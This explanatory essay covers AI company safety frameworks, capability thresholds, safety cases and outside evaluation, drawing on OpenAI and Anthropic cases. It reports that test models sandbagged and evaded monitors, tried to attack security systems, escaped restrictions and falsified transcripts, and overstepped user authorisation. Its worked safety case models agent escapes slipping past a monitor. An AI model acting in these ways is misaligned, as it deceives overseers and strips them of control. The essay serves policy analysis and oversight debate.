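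Political pressure is more plausible than a lawsuit. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Vought had earlier encouraged agencies to work with trading partners against "unnecessary regulatory divergences" from risk-based approaches. A government that feared tariffs might weaken its AI law or enforce it less. But the threats have been about costs and discrimination more than scientific evidence, and there is little sign so far that trade pressure has led any country to add a demand for proof to its AI rules.

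## Company thresholds and safety cases

Companies were writing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. These policies matter because a developer can stop work on its own model within a day, while California has to ask a court.

### Conditional commitments

Most of these policies consist largely of conditional commitments. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. The UK government's 2023 guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, says companies should also be prepared to pause development or release if the safeguards are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three of the policies it first compared included conditions for halting.

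A company that publishes its threshold early cannot dismiss new evidence as freely as the tobacco companies did. It is also harder for the company's critics to demand the strictest safeguards for a model that is clearly below the threshold.

How much room for judgment a threshold leaves depends on its wording. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the level above "High" in cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The commitment specifies what the evidence must show, but OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many", so someone still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

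### Two precautions at OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models came out seven months later and was too small to show whether the precaution had been necessary. If OpenAI had waited for such a trial before adding safeguards, it would have released the agent without them and still lacked a clear answer.

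The second case moved faster. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It had expert opinions and a few days of preliminary test results. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring Astra's actions whenever the model worked as an agent.

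OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. By then the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In July, OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until six days after the break-in ended. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

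OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

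This is good evidence of the ability because testers watched the model use it. Whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems is debatable, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

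The evidence that the safeguards are adequate is weaker than the evidence that the model is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and account monitoring. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on those other layers.

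Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be getting less effective at catching misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less misconduct than Sol's did. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it did so undetected, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. In another test, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but less so because the model can hide what it is doing.

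### When doubt triggers the safeguard

Under the rule of demonstrated risk, OpenAI could have continued ordinary work on Astra through most of August, because nobody had yet established that the model was Critical. Because the standard was "cannot rule out", the lack of evidence was instead a reason to apply the stricter controls while OpenAI looked for more. This resembles a provisional measure under Article 5.7 of the WTO agreement, and OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion in only 25 days.

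Taken literally, the standard would restrict every model, since nobody can completely rule out an ability. A company therefore has to decide how small a chance it will ignore. Suppose it considers a model dangerous if a certain attack succeeds at least 1 percent of the time, because an attacker could run the model hundreds of times. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 failures in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They must also get the best performance they can from the model during those attempts.

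A company that must keep safeguards in place until it rules out a risk has a reason to test thoroughly, because a good enough test could free it from them. A company that may sell until someone demonstrates harm has the opposite incentive. But the requirement only works if the company applies the standard honestly. OpenAI decides for itself when it has ruled out a risk, and another company could claim to have done so after only ten attempts.

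### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy set a stricter consequence for inadequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards each required, and would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

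On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one without this commitment. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This worry is reasonable, since a pause by a careful company could leave less careful ones to build the most advanced models. But competition also makes companies want to continue without adequate safeguards, so a pledge that lapses under competition offers little protection. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

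Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for published plans, regular risk reports and some external review. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. California had already taken a similar approach in SB 53.

Anthropic still uses thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the first of the company's two chemical and biological thresholds but not the second. The first concerns help with known kinds of weapons, and the second concerns help with new ones that could be far more destructive.

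These judgements require more inference than OpenAI's judgement about cybersecurity did. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, but they cannot ask anyone to make a biological weapon, so they rely on written tests, specialist reviews of the model's advice, and trials with safer laboratory tasks. As a result, a company can rarely prove that a model has reached a biological threshold, and often treats the threshold as reached because the evidence is worrying enough.

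Deciding that a model has not reached a threshold also takes judgement. Specialists may find that a model makes serious mistakes when it tries to design something new, but those mistakes may not stop a skilled team from using it. The specialists also cannot compare the model's advice with a known design, because the weapon does not exist. The second threshold therefore has the least direct evidence, even though it covers the worst possible outcome.

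### How a safety case works

A capability threshold marks when a company needs safeguards. To show that the safeguards are enough, the company can write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

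A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent write software on its own computers:

- Claim: the agent will cause no more than five undetected break-ins a month outside the company.
- Argument: the agent rarely tries to break out, the isolated environment stops most attempts, and a monitor catches most of the rest.
- Evidence: the agent tried to break out in 1 of every 1,000 trial tasks, testers got out of the environment in 1 percent of their attempts, and the monitor missed 3 percent of the escapes they staged.

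If the agent does 10 million tasks a month, it will try to break out 10,000 times. About 100 attempts will succeed, and the monitor will miss three of them. The claim appears to hold.

But the calculation is valid only if the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the failures of the isolated environment. An agent that can escape may also be able to hide its escape. If the monitor missed every successful escape, there would be 100 undetected break-ins a month. This is a realistic worry, because the July agents got past their restrictions and falsified parts of their transcripts. The company can test for this by having its most capable agents try to defeat both layers at once.

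A critic can see which assumption a safety case's conclusion depends on and ask for evidence about it. That is difficult if a company announces only that its model passed a series of tests.

### What OpenAI wants before training continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI extended this idea to training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results.

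OpenAI would ideally like the documents to reach the standard of safety cases, but stops just short of demanding this. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has now introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

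The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing). After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

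The guidelines also call for training to stop automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI's managers did not understand a warning before the July break-in. An automatic pause would depend less on managers understanding a warning, but the monitor would still have to raise one.

### Who checks the developer's case

One objection to safety cases is that developers write their own, and under OpenAI's guidelines the company's executives also approve them. A colleague's dissent helps, but the colleague works for the same company and may own shares in it.

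Safety cases can fail, as one did for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the work had missed serious dangers because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

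A company may still act on bad test results. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another article by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold it. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that was dangerous but very profitable.

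The usual reply is to bring in outside evaluators. In September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall well short of that pledge.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they tried. These claims form much of a safety case. The last is the most doubtful, because OpenAI has admitted that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

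OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These protections are reasonable for a company with trade secrets, but they make it hard to report a problem that only employees know about.

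The other agreements are also narrow. METR will examine one large training run, though it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's tests and cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

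The agreements are still an improvement on METR's six-day visit in August. Their most serious weakness is that OpenAI chose the evaluators and had to approve the scope of their work. Legally required audits could remove some of that control.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) would give regulators a larger role. It argues that developers know the most about safety methods but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Regulators know too little to write detailed rules, but are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. The paper therefore recommends broad legal principles and close oversight at first, with more specific rules later.

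A regulator would need skilled staff to do this well, and hiring them away from AI companies is expensive. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five developers to cover, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

### No agreed standard of proof

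Even an independent reviewer needs to know how convincing a safety case must be. Designers of large airliners generally have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They can do this by combining the measured failure rates of parts that behave much the same on every flight. AI developers have no comparable number for escape or sabotage, and a new model may not behave like the last one. OpenAI released Astra on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which leaves open what "sufficiently" means.

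Some companies now want common standards. OpenAI wrote that these could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could make safety cases easier to compare, but if the three companies run it, they would have an interest in setting standards they can all meet.

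OpenAI's most ambitious proposal came around the start of December. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology publication InfoCom, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability limit. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal would put the burden of proof on developers before anyone had demonstrated harm, but Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce it.

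They suggest setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. If only the developer can measure whether a model is within the limit, companies would again be grading themselves.

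### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

Setting a threshold early has no advantage if a company can change it when a model gets close. Anthropic's pledge to pause is the clearest example. Anthropic also published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy within 91 days of version 3.0. Frequent revision may be reasonable, since a policy written in 2023 could easily misjudge the models of 2026. But readers who compare the versions cannot easily tell whether a change reflects better knowledge or commercial pressure.

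OpenAI still makes a firmer promise to "slow or stop" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. But since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Like Anthropic's new policy, this makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

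A written pledge is also a poor predictor of whether a company will pause. InfoCom reports that in 2026, after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

A law can make it harder for a company to rewrite its safety framework while still letting it correct mistakes. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices meet California's and Europe's requirements. But the California law still lets a company weaken the safeguards attached to a threshold first and explain afterwards. A stronger rule would keep the old threshold in force for any model already in training, or require an outside reviewer to approve the change. Either would stop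 a company from relaxing a threshold just as a model is about to cross it.
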